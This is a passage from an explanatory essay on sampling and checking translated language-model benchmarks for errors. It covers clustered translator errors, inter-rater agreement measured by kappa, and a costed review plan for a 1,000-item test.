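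Software also makes both kinds of mistake, passing bad translations and failing good ones. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, a language model graded translations of English tests into Indian languages, and another step corrected the ones that failed. Native speakers then read everything that still failed and a random 20% of what had passed. They judged 26.9% of the passed items they read invalid, and found that 45.2% of the failed ones needed no changes.

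The released tests include the speakers' corrections, but the passed items that nobody read remain uncorrected. Of every 100 passed items, the speakers read 20 and would have found about five invalid. At the same rate, about 21 of the other 80 would also be invalid.

### Errors that come in bunches

Errors are rarely spread evenly. Goyal and colleagues warn that when a language has few translators, one who is not perfectly fluent can spoil the quality of the translations for the whole language. Checking fifty items from one weak translator reveals a lot about that person's work but little about anyone else's.

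Statisticians describe this with a correlation *r* between items by the same translator. At 0, a fault in one item gives no hint about that translator's other items. At 1, each translator's items are either all sound or all faulty. If a sample of *n* items has *m* from each translator, it is worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent items. Take a large project with dozens of translators, and a sample with 50 items from each of four. With a correlation of 0.2, those 200 items carry the information of about 19 independent ones. Reading 100 from each of the four instead still gives only about 19, whereas 25 from each of eight translators gives about 34.

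The 0.2 is an assumption, and a project needs long records to measure the actual value. *A Bayesian approach to translators' reliability assessment* (2022) used more than 74,000 reviewed jobs from the company Translated to model the reliability of over 300 translators and reviewers.

This loss of precision occurs only when the result has to cover translators who are not in the sample. If four people translated the entire test, a random sample from all four has its usual precision.

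Results for items that share a text are also correlated. *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a study of tests for sign language translation, scores each sentence with five or six questions on average. It resamples whole sentences to calculate its confidence intervals, because treating the questions as independent would make the intervals too narrow. The same caution applies to a reading test with several questions per passage, and to the FLORES+ recheck described earlier, whose 50 sentences came from only about 14 articles.

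The remedy is to divide the test into groups and sample at random within each. The most important grouping is by translator. Grouping by subject is also useful, since Goyal and colleagues found that within a language one type of source text could have up to 10% more errors than the others, though the type varied between languages. If the groups differ in size, the team has to weight each group's error rate by its size. Suppose one translator did 800 items and another 200, and samples of 100 from each show error rates of 2% and 20%. The estimated rate for the whole test is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, whereas a plain average would give 11%.

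Each language needs its own sample and published result. In the Indian tests, speakers judged 95.9% of the Nepali translations valid but only 46.6% of the Tamil ones, so an average over the languages would mislead users of both.

### Two ratings that seldom agree

When two people check each item, we can see how much the result depends on the rater. For the African Winogrande translations, at least one of the two raters called 5.3% of the items completely wrong, but both did so for only 0.2%.

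The standard measure of agreement beyond chance is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

We can estimate kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, from the two published percentages. 5.3% of items were rated "completely wrong" by at least one rater, and 0.2% by both. If the raters used that label equally often, each used it for 2.75% of items, because 2 × 2.75% − 0.2% = 5.3%. They agreed on 94.9% of items, made up of the 0.2% that both rejected and the 94.7% that neither did. Two people picking items at random at that rate would agree on 0.0275² + 0.9725², or 94.65%. Kappa is therefore about 0.05.

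The full counts in the appendix by Alhanai and colleagues give nearly the same result. Raters rejected 3.4% of items in the first ratings and 2.1% in the second, which makes kappa about 0.06. For the full three-point rating, the appendix lists kappas from −0.02 in Zulu to 0.21 in Shona, with an average of 0.08.

Kappa tends to be low when nearly every item gets the same rating, as Alhanai and colleagues point out, but the raw counts also differ widely. In Igbo, 16 of the 3,674 items were rated completely wrong in the first ratings and 405 in the second. In Sesotho, the counts were 107 and zero. Sepedi was the exception, with a kappa of about 0.40 for this rating.

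Raters may agree poorly because most of the rejections were false alarms and few items were really wrong, or because the rejections were right and both raters missed most of the errors. Across all the languages, only 7% of the items rejected in the first rating were also rejected in the second, and 12% of those rejected in the second were also rejected in the first. If every rejection was correct and the two raters noticed errors independently, the true share of completely wrong items would be nearly 30%. That is probably far too high, but the counts don't rule it out.

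Haste may be part of the reason. Each rating cost 6 to 8 cents, depending on how many languages the bill covers. The team says it paid more than $7.30 an hour. At $7.30, 6 to 8 cents covers 30 to 40 seconds of work, and in that time a freelancer had to compare two sentences and answer two questions about them.

### A plan for a 1,000-item test

If four people have each translated 250 multiple-choice questions into one language, software should first check all 1,000 for things it can verify exactly, such as missing or duplicated options, changed numbers and a shifted answer key. In *SEATauBench*, a check of this kind found 2,849 places where a product's name in an order did not match the catalogue, and any sample of 90 texts would have missed some of them.

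The team then chooses about 150 items for two speakers to read in full. Automatic quality scores can help pick them, and Thellmann and colleagues recommend using the scores this way to complement human review. The items should also include questions where one word decides the answer, such as "not" or "least", and questions where several strong models give the same answer but it differs from the key.

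The team draws 200 of the other 850 items at random, 50 from each translator, spread across the subjects. The two speakers read these as well, without conferring, along with 50 items from outside the sample that have errors planted in them. They should not know which items have planted errors. A third speaker settles disagreements.

The costs below assume three minutes per reading, five minutes per disagreement and pay of $15.50 an hour. *WorldSpeech* (2026), a collection of transcribed speech, reports paying native or fluent speakers that rate to check transcripts. The costs exclude platform fees, and checking may cost more for languages whose speakers are hard to find.

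| Task | Items | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two speakers read the suspicious items | 150 | 15 | $232.50 |
| Two speakers read the random sample | 200 | 20 | $310.00 |
| Two speakers read the planted errors | 50 | 5 | $77.50 |
| A third speaker settles disagreements | 120 | 10 | $155.00 |
| Total | | 50 | $775.00 |

At five cents a word, translating 1,000 questions of 39 words costs $1,950, so the check adds about 40%.

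For the same $775, one speaker could read every item once. If 100 items were faulty and the speaker caught 60%, the team would fix 60 errors but would not know that 40 remained. On a test this small, that is still reasonable if the team cares more about fixing errors than about knowing the error rate. On a test of 14,000 items, one full reading would cost $10,850, while the random sample and the planted errors would cost no more than before.

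Suppose the speakers find ten real errors in the random sample and 40 of the 50 planted ones. The observed error rate is 5%, and dividing by the 0.8 detection rate gives an estimated true rate of 6.25%, or about 53 of the 850 items. The team has corrected ten, so about 43 faulty items probably remain, with a range of roughly 16 to 86 from sampling error alone. If models can only guess at these items, 43 of them would lower the score of a model with a true accuracy of 90% by about 2.8 points. If that is too much, the team can pay the two speakers about $1,000 more to read the remaining 650 items.

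The published record should then contain:

- how the team chose the items, and how many people read from each translator and subject;
- the errors found, by severity, with the error rate and its interval;
- the share of planted errors that the speakers caught;
- both speakers' original ratings, and the changes that the third speaker made;
- the reviewers' instructions, qualifications and pay.

The data file should mark each item as read by two people, read by one or unread, so that anyone who doubts a score can recalculate it on the checked items. The file must not include the planted errors.
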